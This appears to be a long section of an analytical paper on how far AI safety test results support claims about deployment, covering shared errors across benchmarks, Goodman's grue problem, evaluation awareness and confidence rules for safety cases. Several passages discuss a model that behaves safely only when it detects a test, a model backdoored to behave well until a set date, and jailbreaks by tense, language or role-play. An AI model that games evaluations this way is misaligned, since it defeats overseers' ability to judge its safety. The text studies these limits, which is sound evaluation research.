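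The distance between prompts is an imperfect guide to whether two tests share an error. M may refuse two requests that have no words in common because its developer trained it on both. This is especially likely with public benchmarks, because their prompts can end up in the training data. If M passes AdvBench and HarmBench because it was trained on their requests, both clean results have the same explanation, and neither is evidence about how M responds to new requests. An expert who invents new attacks would test this better than a third public benchmark.

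As we saw with partial exchangeability, prompts are evidence about jobs only to the extent that M's failure rates on the two are correlated. Varying the tests helps avoid repeating the same errors, but tests with too little in common may not bear on the same claim.

### One policy for every test

M itself could be the shared cause of error if it is dangerous but behaves well whenever it detects a test. Kaur argues that this would limit what all the tests together can reveal.

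Suppose that when M infers it is being tested, it adopts one policy for the whole evaluation, such as refusing anything risky. Whether M is dangerous then affects its results in the prompts, the jobs and the red-team campaigns only by affecting which policy it chooses. The data processing inequality, a rule from information theory, implies that the results can't carry more information about M's safety, on average, than the policy does. Even someone who saw the policy directly would still have some doubt about M's safety, and the test results are only indirect evidence of the policy.

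Likelihood ratios show the limit most clearly. Suppose a safe M always follows the careful policy during tests, while a dangerous M has an 80 percent chance of following it throughout the tests and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If the developer could read M's policy and found that it was the careful one, the likelihood ratio for "dangerous" would be 0.8. No set of clean results can have a lower ratio, because a dangerous M on the careful policy produces exactly the same results as a safe M. If M was 30 percent likely to be dangerous before the tests, it is still at least 25.5 percent likely to be dangerous after clean results, however many and varied the tests.

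That is at most 0.32 bits of support, whereas the five red-team campaigns seemed to give 15.85 bits when treated as independent. The limit depends heavily on how often a dangerous M would adopt the careful policy. If it would do so 5 percent of the time, clean results could cut the odds of danger by a factor of up to 20. The developer has no good way to measure that rate, because doing so would require dangerous models that hide what they are.

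The limit applies only to reassuring results. If M does something in one test that only a dangerous model would do, that shows M is dangerous, whatever policy it followed in the other tests. The limit also applies only if one policy governs all the tests. M might recognise a benchmark prompt as a test but not a job that uses a company's real files, in which case the job provides separate evidence. Records of M's training and studies of its internal workings need not depend on its behaviour, although they have their own sources of error.

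Kaur uses the argument to suggest that the earlier limits on rare harms also apply to testers who adapt to M's answers or use other AI models to find its weaknesses. If M follows a single policy under test, these methods face a tighter limit, even though they might seem to need far fewer trials than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur concedes that this is not a proof, and regards how well adaptive testing works for rare harms as the most important open question for the paper's results.

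### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers faced the problem of shared error long before AI developers did. Critical systems often have two channels built in different ways, so that one can work when the other fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked whether diversity could strengthen an argument about a system in the same way. A British defence standard had already suggested that a safety case for software could have two legs, one based on mathematical proof and the other on statistical testing.

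Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a simplified case to work out how much a second leg adds to confidence in a claim. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is called on. In the testing leg, the system passes thousands of tests without a failure, but the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct, may be wrong. In the other leg, someone verifies that the program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which the system always passes the tests if the oracle is wrong and always passes verification if the specification is wrong.

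In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12 percent probability that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5 percent. That is a large improvement, but simply multiplying 12 percent by 12 percent would give 1.4 percent, which is far too low.

How much verification helps depends on whether the two flaws tend to occur together. In another example, the oracle and the specification are each 80 percent likely to be correct, and there is a 10 percent chance that both are wrong. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4 percent, and adding verification lowers it only to 6.2 percent. If the flaws were unrelated, both would be wrong only 4 percent of the time. For the same evidence, Littlewood and Wright's formula then gives a doubt of 6.6 percent from testing alone, and adding verification cuts it by about half, to 3.2 percent.

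Adding a second kind of evidence can even lower confidence in a claim. Littlewood and Wright give a case in which confidence starts at 80 percent. A successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96 percent. With both, confidence is 96.7 percent, so adding the verification to the tests lowers it by about three percentage points.

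This happens because, in this example, the system would pass verification against a correct specification only about 1 percent of the time but would always pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. A wrong specification also makes a wrong oracle much more likely, so the tests lose much of their value too.

Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold beliefs like these, and some of the numbers look implausible. They looked for the opposite case, in which clean tests weaken a successful verification, and didn't find one. For the stricter claim that the system never fails, they prove that clean tests never lower confidence in it. Their example is best read as a warning about results that are too good. If well-behaved AI models usually make a few mistakes on some benchmark and M gets a perfect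 score, M's developer should check whether the judge was working and whether the questions had leaked into the training data.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds high confidence hard to reach in an argument about cyber misuse whose claims must all be true, and suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might raise confidence in an AI safety case. For M, the developer might base one sub-argument on the 520 prompts and another on the expert campaigns. But if the automatic judge and the red teams both use the developer's written definition of harm, that definition determines both what M must not do and what the tests count as a failure. If it omits leaks of private data, for example, M can leak data in front of the judge and all five teams without anyone recording a failure. Having outsiders write their own definition before they see the developer's would remove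 that shared flaw, which another 520 prompts under the old definition could not do.

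## Does a result from the tests hold in deployment?

Suppose M's developer has removed that flaw too. The judges work, outsiders have written their own definition of harm, and M's clean results are genuine. Those results still come from tests, and the developer wants to make a claim about deployment, when customers use M after its release.

### Rival descriptions of the same 520 answers

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a set of observations settles little about the next case. Every emerald examined so far is green. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the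 second implies that it will be blue.

M's clean run on 520 prompts also fits rival hypotheses. M may refuse harmful requests however they are worded (the content hypothesis), or refuse only those worded like the test prompts and answer the rest (the wording hypothesis). Suppose the developer assigns a probability of 60 percent to the content hypothesis, 30 percent to the wording hypothesis, and 10 percent to a third, that M gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 20 regardless of wording. The clean run practically eliminates the third hypothesis, because if it were true, such a run would have about one chance in 400 billion. The probabilities of the other two rise to 67 and 33 percent, but the odds between them remain 2 to 1. Another 50,000 prompts in the same wording would not change those odds.

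Carnap's functions can't separate the two either. Suppose that instead of "clean", the developer records the property "clean if the wording is like the test's, harmful if it isn't". All 520 answers have this property, so c* gives a probability of 521/522 that the next one has it too. If the next prompt has a new wording, that is a 99.8 percent probability of a harmful answer. Goodman objected that theories like Carnap's work only for someone who has already put the right words into the language. *Goodman's Paradox* similarly concludes that "green" and "grue" get the same probability however much information goes into the confirmation functions, and that exchangeability doesn't help.

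Goodman's own answer was that we should project "green" onto new cases because it is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none. "Refuses harmful requests" is well entrenched as a description of people, since a pharmacist who refuses to sell poison to a customer who asks in English will also refuse one who asks in French. It has a worse record as a description of AI models. Kaur points to published attacks that get around refusals by putting the request in the past tense, in another language, in code or into a role-play. Entrenchment therefore gives M's developer little reason to prefer the content hypothesis.

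Another answer appeals to background knowledge, especially about causes. *Goodman's Paradox* considers imaginary cases in which it would be reasonable to project "grue", and it is easy to imagine one involving AI. If someone had tampered with M's training data so that M behaved well only until a certain date, a developer who knew this should expect M's behavior to change then, even after a million clean answers.

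The developer can also collect evidence by changing the wording on purpose. Suppose that, on the wording hypothesis, M would give harmful answers to 30 percent of the requests if they were put in the past tense. The probability of getting no harmful answers to 50 such requests would then be about one in 56 million, so that result would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, which 50,000 more prompts in the old wording couldn't provide. Other rival hypotheses would remain, such as "refuses harmful requests in English, in either tense". Someone has to judge which rivals are worth testing, and the 520 answers don't help with that.

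### Norton's local facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that whether any induction is good depends on this kind of knowledge. In his view, no formula for induction applies everywhere, and the facts of each domain determine which inferences are sound there. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) describes his standard example. If a few samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does. The same number of wax samples would not support such a conclusion, although the two arguments have the same form. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas people call many different mixtures "wax".

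If Norton is right, Carnap was looking for something that doesn't exist, because logic alone can't determine how strongly 520 clean answers support the prediction that the 521st will be clean. Nor can it show that samples of bismuth share a melting point while samples of wax may not. Norton also reports a proof that no calculus of induction can start from the evidence alone and settle the support for every hypothesis. Carnap's later work fits this view, because each improvement still required the user to supply something: first λ, then the choice of headings, then the similarity between kinds of trial. Carnap treated these as gaps in the system, but on Norton's view no better system would close them, because filling them takes facts about AI models.

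The formula c* may still be right in a particular domain. The forecast of 521/522 would be exactly right if M's answers were independent and its harm rate had been drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100 percent, but the rate was not chosen that way.

A Bayesian can reply that such facts belong in the prior and that the rest of the method still works. Norton accepts this where background facts show that probabilities apply, but he says the user of the method must show that they do. The developer could show this for prompts drawn at random from a known source. It would be much harder to show for the claim "M will cause a serious incident next year".

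The difficulty with Norton's view is that the facts it relies on are usually results of earlier inductions, which rest on still earlier facts. For bismuth, centuries of chemistry support those facts. For M, the developer would need a fact such as "models trained in this way refuse because of what a request asks for, not how it is worded". The evidence for it would have to come from other AI models, which brings back the reference class problem. Until someone establishes such a fact, the developer should treat M more like wax than like bismuth.

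### Sound studies that don't join up

It usually takes several inferences to get from a benchmark result to a claim about deployment, and different people supply the evidence for each one. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two inferences can each be warranted even when combining them is not.

Two test results can both be correct without showing that a tool will be reliable in deployment. In one example, a model correctly answers 90 percent of legal questions that come with the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in memos drafted by a research tool. If the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20 percent of requests, and nothing in the memo reveals the gap, a fifth of the reviewed memos will still be defective. Neither study measured this failure, because the model was given the texts it needed and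 the lawyers were looking for invented cases, not missing ones.

Something similar has happened with legal research tools. Vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, because the tools searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries for two leading products.

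The chain of inference can also fail when both studies concern the same drafts and defects. Suppose one study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another shows that reviewers catch 90 percent of defects. The table illustrates one of Reynolds's cases with invented numbers.

| System | Defective drafts per 100 | Caught in review | Left in final memos | Forecast from the 90% average |
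|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Low benchmark score | 40 | 39 | 1 | 4 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, which is 90 percent. But the high-scoring system mostly leaves cases out, which is hard to notice, while the low-scoring one mostly invents them, which is easy to check. The forecast therefore ranks the two systems in the wrong order. If review never adds a defect, the correct calculation for each system is

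P(final defect) = P(draft defect) × P(reviewer misses it, given that it came from this system)

The review study measured only how often reviewers miss a defect on average. Using that average for every system assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss a defect no matter which system wrote the draft.

### A law firm's own test

Reynolds then works through an invented case. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model. An employment-law group in Ontario wants to use a product built on that model to draft research memos on only two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. A lawyer will check the memos line by line.

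The group takes 200 past requests of each type, one per client file. Before anyone sees a draft, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The tool drafts every memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases added near the top of its search results. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point made, or if a required authority is missing.

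The group decides in advance that it will accept a use if the 95 percent upper bound on the defect rate after review is below 3 percent and every citation in the final memos points to a real source. It will reject the use if the lower bound is above 3 percent or if any citation in a final memo points to a source that doesn't exist. It will treat any other result as unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Bound on defect rate | Dead citations left | Verdict |
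|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

With normal search results, a lawyer's review removed 37 of 38 defects from the termination memos but only 34 of 52 from the notice memos. The group therefore can't measure how well review works on one type of request and apply the result to the other. Reynolds also rules out pooling the unresolved row with the row above, because normal drafts aren't evidence about how the tool handles irrelevant cases. Pooling would make the unresolved row pass, since three defects in 400 give an upper bound of about 1.9 percent.

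None of the four verdicts depends on the developer's benchmark score. All 400 requests went to one system with one score, so the study can't show whether higher scores go with fewer defects. Testing that would require running several systems on the same requests. Reynolds concludes that the local study replaces the inference from the benchmark and does nothing to confirm it. The group can use the tool for termination clauses without knowing whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning.

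### What differs between M's tests and its use

To find breaks in a chain before relying on it, Reynolds proposes writing down five things about the cases studied and the same five about the cases in the conclusion. For M's prompts, the record might look like this:

| | The 520 prompts | M in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | M alone | M with tools, memory and filters |
| Population | A fixed public list | Whatever customers and attackers send |
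| Conditions | One question, one answer | Long conversations and jobs, with access to files |
| Outcome | A judge marks the answer harmful | Someone suffers harm |
| Period | One week, one version | Months, with updates |

The tests and deployment differ in every row, and for each difference the developer needs either evidence that it is harmless or a narrower claim. Reynolds admits that filling in the record doesn't make an inference sound, and that a developer can make a failing claim pass by narrowing it. The results are invented, so they show only how the method sorts evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use it make better decisions.

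The difference in the population row can have a large effect by itself. Suppose M gives harmful answers to only one kind of prompt, which makes up one in 100,000 prompts like those in the test but 20 percent of those that customers send. M has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean run on the 520 prompts, yet in deployment up to a fifth of its answers could be harmful. A clean result does limit the harm rate on prompts like those in the test, but Kaur uses an argument of this form to show that it sets no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the developer adds an assumption that links the two.

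One such assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, and that M's harm rate on each kind is the same in both. Each kind then contributes at most ten times as much harm in deployment, so the 95 percent bound rises from 0.57 to 5.7 percent. If some kinds could be 175 times as common, the bound would exceed 100 percent and rule nothing out. Someone must also decide which prompts are of the same kind, which is another form of Goodman's problem.

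Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries indicates that the assumption needs to be justified. On two measures of similarity, prompts within the benchmarks score 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but only about 0.06 against the real queries. A gap is expected, because the queries come from ordinary use and most people don't ask a chatbot for help with crimes. Kaur stresses that the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send. Nobody has compared the benchmarks with real attacks, which is the comparison a claim about deliberate misuse needs, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used for it.

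### Does the score measure safety?

The outcome row concerns construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An extraversion questionnaire has construct validity if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78 percent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53 percent offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

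In one of their examples, the test questions come from a mathematics exam taken without calculators, a convenient source that can mislead. The exam's numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

Most of the 445 benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning, and only about 8 percent concern alignment, so the percentages describe the field in general and may not hold for safety tests. The judgements were also not clear-cut, as agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, but readers have no way to tell whether it is.

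A narrower criticism concerns tests that ask a model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example in which the model is told that it is a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Inferring an agent's behaviour from such answers requires assuming that the model behaves the same way once it has a scaffold (the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands), and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

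Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the scaffold. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines and offers a few options, whereas an agent in an office would have to find the same facts in emails, chat messages and documents, mostly about other things, and without a list of options. They concede that their case is preliminary and the question is open.

This criticism applies only partly to M's prompts. When M refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the refusal is itself the behaviour in question, not a prediction of it. The criticism is stronger when the developer uses the same answers to predict how M will behave in jobs.

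### The same model under other conditions

Even small changes in conditions can affect a score. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two bias and safety benchmarks to one OpenAI model, both through the programming interface that testers normally use and through the public chat page. Without web search, the chat page was slightly less accurate on both benchmarks. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and made the chat page the more accurate route on one benchmark. When they asked the same question three times under the same conditions, the answers disagreed on up to 21 percent of questions. These results cover only one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how much a harm rate would change, but they do show that the object row needs to specify more than "the model".

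An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the typical overall score moved by less than one point. A customer who wants M for one kind of job therefore needs to know which agent task it failed, as well as that it failed one in 20.

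Testing always differs from deployment in that M is being tested, and M may behave well only when it detects this. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to pick up signs of a test, such as the format of the questions.

In one experiment in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 35 openly available models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings and used another AI model to judge the answers. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the requests with no framing, 12.2 percent when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2 percent when it mentioned that a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change in compliance.

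The result depended heavily on the judge. When Nayan and colleagues scored the answers by searching for keywords instead, only one of the 140 changes was significant, and the average for the "real" framing was 17.3 percent, close to the 17.9 percent without framing. A developer who checked M with a keyword rule could easily conclude that framing made no difference.

In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, models were on average more careful when the prompt described the situation as real than when it gave no framing. These averages don't straightforwardly support their view that benchmark results give an optimistic picture of how safely a model will behave in use. A sentence in a prompt is a poor imitation of deployment, and most of the models were small. Still, the experiment shows that such cues can change how a model responds to a harmful request, and that the direction of the change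 depends on the cue and the model. M's developer therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a standard safety margin to the test results.

The developer can avoid some of this guesswork by observing M where it will be used. Reynolds suggests a shadow phase, in which the system runs alongside ordinary work and nobody acts on its output. If M did 300 separate jobs for a customer in a shadow phase without a breach, the 95 percent upper bound on its breach rate would be 1 percent, for that customer's jobs and that version of M. Because the jobs would be real, they would contain fewer signs of a test. But attackers don't take part in a shadow phase, so it covers only ordinary use, as Kaur's 9,089 queries do.

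## How are separate results combined into one judgement?

A shadow phase adds one more result to M's record, but the release board still needs a single judgement. The simplest way to reach one is to turn each result into a likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios.

The ratio for each result is its probability if M is dangerous divided by its probability if M is safe. M's clean run on 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.07, comparing a harm rate of 1 percent with one of 0.5 percent. One breach in 20 jobs has a ratio of 1.6, comparing a breach rate of 10 percent with one of 1 percent. The five failed red-team campaigns have a ratio of about 1/59 if there is a 1 percent chance that all five teams share a blind spot. One reported failure on a proxy test had a ratio of 0.27 in the earlier example. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 0.0005, which would lower a board's probability that M is dangerous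 from 20 percent to about 0.01 percent.

That number is worthless because the four results are evidence about different hypotheses. Suppose the board instead assigns each of four dangers a 20 percent probability and updates each probability using only the result of the test for that danger.

| Danger | Before the tests | After its own test |
|---|---|---|
| M often gives harmful answers | 20% | 1.8% |
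| M often breaches its instructions in jobs | 20% | 29% |
| Skilled attackers can get harmful output from M | 20% | 0.4% |
| M has a hidden dangerous capability | 20% | 6.3% |

If the dangers are independent, the probability that M has none of them rises from 41 to 65 percent, far below the 99.99 percent that the single product implied. The breach made one danger more likely, and the clean prompts can't offset that increase.

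Multiplying ratios also requires the results to be independent given the hypothesis, which often fails even when two results do concern the same claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses a formula for what a second result adds to the first:

P(claim given both results) / P(claim given the first) = P(second given the claim and the first) / P(second given the first)

The ratio is close to 1 when the first result already made the second easy to predict, which is why repeating the same kind of test added so little earlier. Using the formula requires an estimate of how predictable the second result was given the first, and separately calculated ratios don't contain that information.

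### An argument instead of a product

Engineers who write safety cases combine evidence in a structured argument. Bloomfield and Rushby set out one method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have developed it since. The developer starts from a top claim, such as "M is safe enough for office customers", and breaks it into subclaims until each one can rest on evidence. Each step may also have a sideclaim stating when the step holds.

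The evidence first supports a claim about what the developer measured, which is that M gave no harmful answer to 520 prompts. A further step leads to the more useful claim that M's harm rate on customers' prompts is below 1 percent. This step relies on the sideclaim that customers' prompts are like the ones in the test. Writing the sideclaim down lets a reviewer see exactly which assumption to challenge, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

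Ideally, the subclaims and the sideclaim together logically imply the parent claim. Most of the uncertainty is then in how well the evidence supports the lowest-level claims. Assessors first use a measure of incremental support, such as the log-likelihood ratio, to check that a result helps distinguish a true claim from a false one. If the evidence is strong enough, they treat the claim as true for the purposes of the argument. They carry forward the probability of the claim given the evidence.

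The developer and outside reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken a step if correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as M's breach, which contradicts the claim "M keeps to its instructions in every job". An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the automatic judge passing everything. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as customers' prompts being unlike the test's.

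In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top. The 520 clean prompts therefore don't make up for the breach, and the developer has to refute the doubt, change M, narrow the claim or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Small doubts can also add up. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

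### Seven components at 99.3 percent

Once the argument has passed this scrutiny, assessors can calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in its parts. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules. If a claim needs all of its subclaims and they are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each subclaim. If nobody knows how the subclaims depend on each other, the assessor adds up the doubt in each, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The sum is an upper limit on the doubt in the parent claim, since the chance that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each is false.

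In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Stephen Barrett and five colleagues tried both rules on a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI model offline within seven days. Its three subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that the developer revises the safety case within five more, and that the AI model goes offline within one day after that. With illustrative probabilities, the product rule gave about 20 percent confidence in the main claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

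They then worked backwards from a target of 95 percent. The fragment has seven components, namely three pieces of evidence, a sideclaim for each, and a sideclaim that no delays occur between the stages. If every component has the same confidence p, the two rules give

product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27 percent

sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 99.29 percent

Every component therefore needs about 99.3 percent confidence. Barrett and his colleagues doubt that anyone could be this confident in claims about how people will respond to future attacks. If confidence in each component is 95 percent, which most people would call high, the product rule gives an overall confidence of 70 percent.

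A full safety case is much larger. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, collected six published arguments averaging 110 pieces of evidence and 21 residual doubts. If a top claim held only when 131 independent items all held, each item would need 99.96 percent confidence for the claim to reach 95 percent. With 99 percent confidence in each item, confidence in the claim would be 27 percent.

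Real arguments rarely need every item, so those figures are too pessimistic for most of them. The rules also penalise thoroughness, because each extra uncertain claim lowers the result. A developer who forgets the sideclaim about delays gets a higher number, even though delays are no less likely.

Another difficulty is that experts give different starting probabilities. Barrett and his colleagues had language models play a panel of experts, who estimate separately and then revise. They argue that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce, and it would, but a panel of similar models could also repeat the same mistake.

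### Rules for subclaims that overlap

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. They choose the rule according to why a step has several subclaims. They consider every scenario in which the parent claim is false and ask which of these each subclaim eliminates.

Sometimes two subclaims give different grounds for the same conclusion. In one example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two methods fail independently, the assessor multiplies the doubts instead of the confidences. Both methods miss a problem only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent of the time, so confidence rises to 99.5 percent.

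Subclaims can also each cover a different part of the possibilities. Suppose 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 percent from another alone and 10 percent from everything else, including both together. If the assessor's confidence is 90, 95 and 80 percent for these parts, the weighted average is 90.5 percent. When each subclaim depends on the one before, as in the seven-day claim, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each subclaim given that the earlier ones hold.

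The next table applies Bloomfield and Rushby's rules to three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All needed, each building on the last (89% and 95% for the later two, given the earlier ones) | Multiply the conditional confidences | 76% |
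| Each covers its own part, with weights of 50, 30 and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | Take the largest | 90% |
| Each gives independent grounds for the whole claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures can give a combined confidence of anything from 55 to 99.7 percent, depending on the rule, so the choice of rule matters more than a few points of confidence in any subclaim. The new rules don't strengthen the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby rework it and find that multiplying was correct, because the developer can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected.

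One of Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations is harsher than it needs to be. If assessors are only 90 percent confident that testing and code analysis are diverse enough, the calculation multiplies the combined confidence of 99.5 percent by 0.9. The result is about 89.6 percent, so adding the analysis would lower confidence from the 95 percent that testing gives alone. But even if the two methods overlap completely, testing still gives 95 percent confidence. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

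The weighted average can err in the opposite direction and make M look too safe. After M's tests, the probabilities that it is free of each of the four dangers were 98, 71, 99.6 and 94 percent. Their plain average is 91 percent, but the probability that M is free of all four was 65 percent. The plain average is the right figure if M will meet exactly one of the dangers and each is equally likely. But in a year of use, M will meet ordinary prompts, long jobs and attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by giving combinations of hazards a separate part in the weighted average. For M, nearly all the weight would go to that part, and the developer would still have to work out the confidence for it.

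### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Littlewood and Wright used for arguments with two legs. Each node stands for something uncertain, arrows show what depends on what, and a table at each node gives its probabilities for every state of the nodes that point to it. For M, one node could be "the judge works", with arrows to the prompt results and the job results. If someone finds that the judge failed on the prompts, updating the network also weakens the job results as evidence.

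This approach requires a great many probabilities, and mistakes among them are hard to see. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, which uses numbers they describe as "plucked from the air", a faulty program passes its tests 33 percent of the time. The probabilities they print give 14 percent, an error that a release board would have little chance of noticing. The published figure would be correct if a faulty program checked by a faulty oracle passed 86 percent of the time, instead of the 30 percent in their table.

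Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets an assessor leave part of the probability unassigned. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche (2015) say the theory differs from Bayesian networks because it measures belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. An expert who watched M do some jobs might put 60 percent on "M keeps to its instructions" and leave the other 40 percent unassigned, rather than putting it on "M doesn't keep to its instructions".

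Suppose a second expert puts 30 percent on "M doesn't" and leaves 70 percent open. Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' numbers for each pair of opinions:

- One for and one against gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, a contradiction, which the rule discards.
- One for and one open gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the claim.
- One open and one against gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 against it.
- Both open gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which stays open.

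Dividing by the remaining 0.82 gives 51 percent for the claim, 15 percent against and 34 percent undecided. A board might well prefer these three figures to a single probability because they show how much is still unknown.

But discarding contradictions can produce absurd results. In a version of a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two reviewers agree that M has exactly one serious fault. One is 99 percent sure that it leaks data, the other is 99 percent sure that it insults users, and each is 1 percent sure that it helps with cyberattacks. Dempster's rule gives a combined certainty of 100 percent that M helps with cyberattacks, because that is the only fault both reviewers thought possible. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They accept that the theory may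 suit the weighing of raw evidence, but they don't think it suits the logical steps higher up in an argument.

Diemert and Weber estimate that applying a Bayesian network method to an argument with about 350 nodes would take 14 hours of work, compared with 26 hours for a Dempster-Shafer method and 13 for Certus, a method they developed themselves. They calculated these times by assuming five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for every other decision, rather than by timing anyone. The Dempster-Shafer method is slower mainly because it requires two judgements per item of evidence instead of one.

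### What twelve proposals had in common

In a 2016 report for NASA, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Most were based on Bayesian networks or on Dempster-Shafer theory and related theories. They changed the inputs in the proposers' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

In one example, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on whether engineers had listed all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. With other methods, overall confidence could stay high when nineteen subclaims were strong and one was very weak. Some methods also gave a higher result when a subclaim was split into parts. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but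 if the developer splits the first into ten parts and keeps 95 percent for each, the average becomes 90.9 percent. Carnap's forecasts similarly depended on the choice of headings.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples don't undermine their method because they check an argument's logic before calculating confidence. Nobody would accept a hazard list as true with only 0.01 percent confidence in it, so the argument would fail that check. They also say that when a test campaign is split into ten parts, each part deserves less confidence than the whole.

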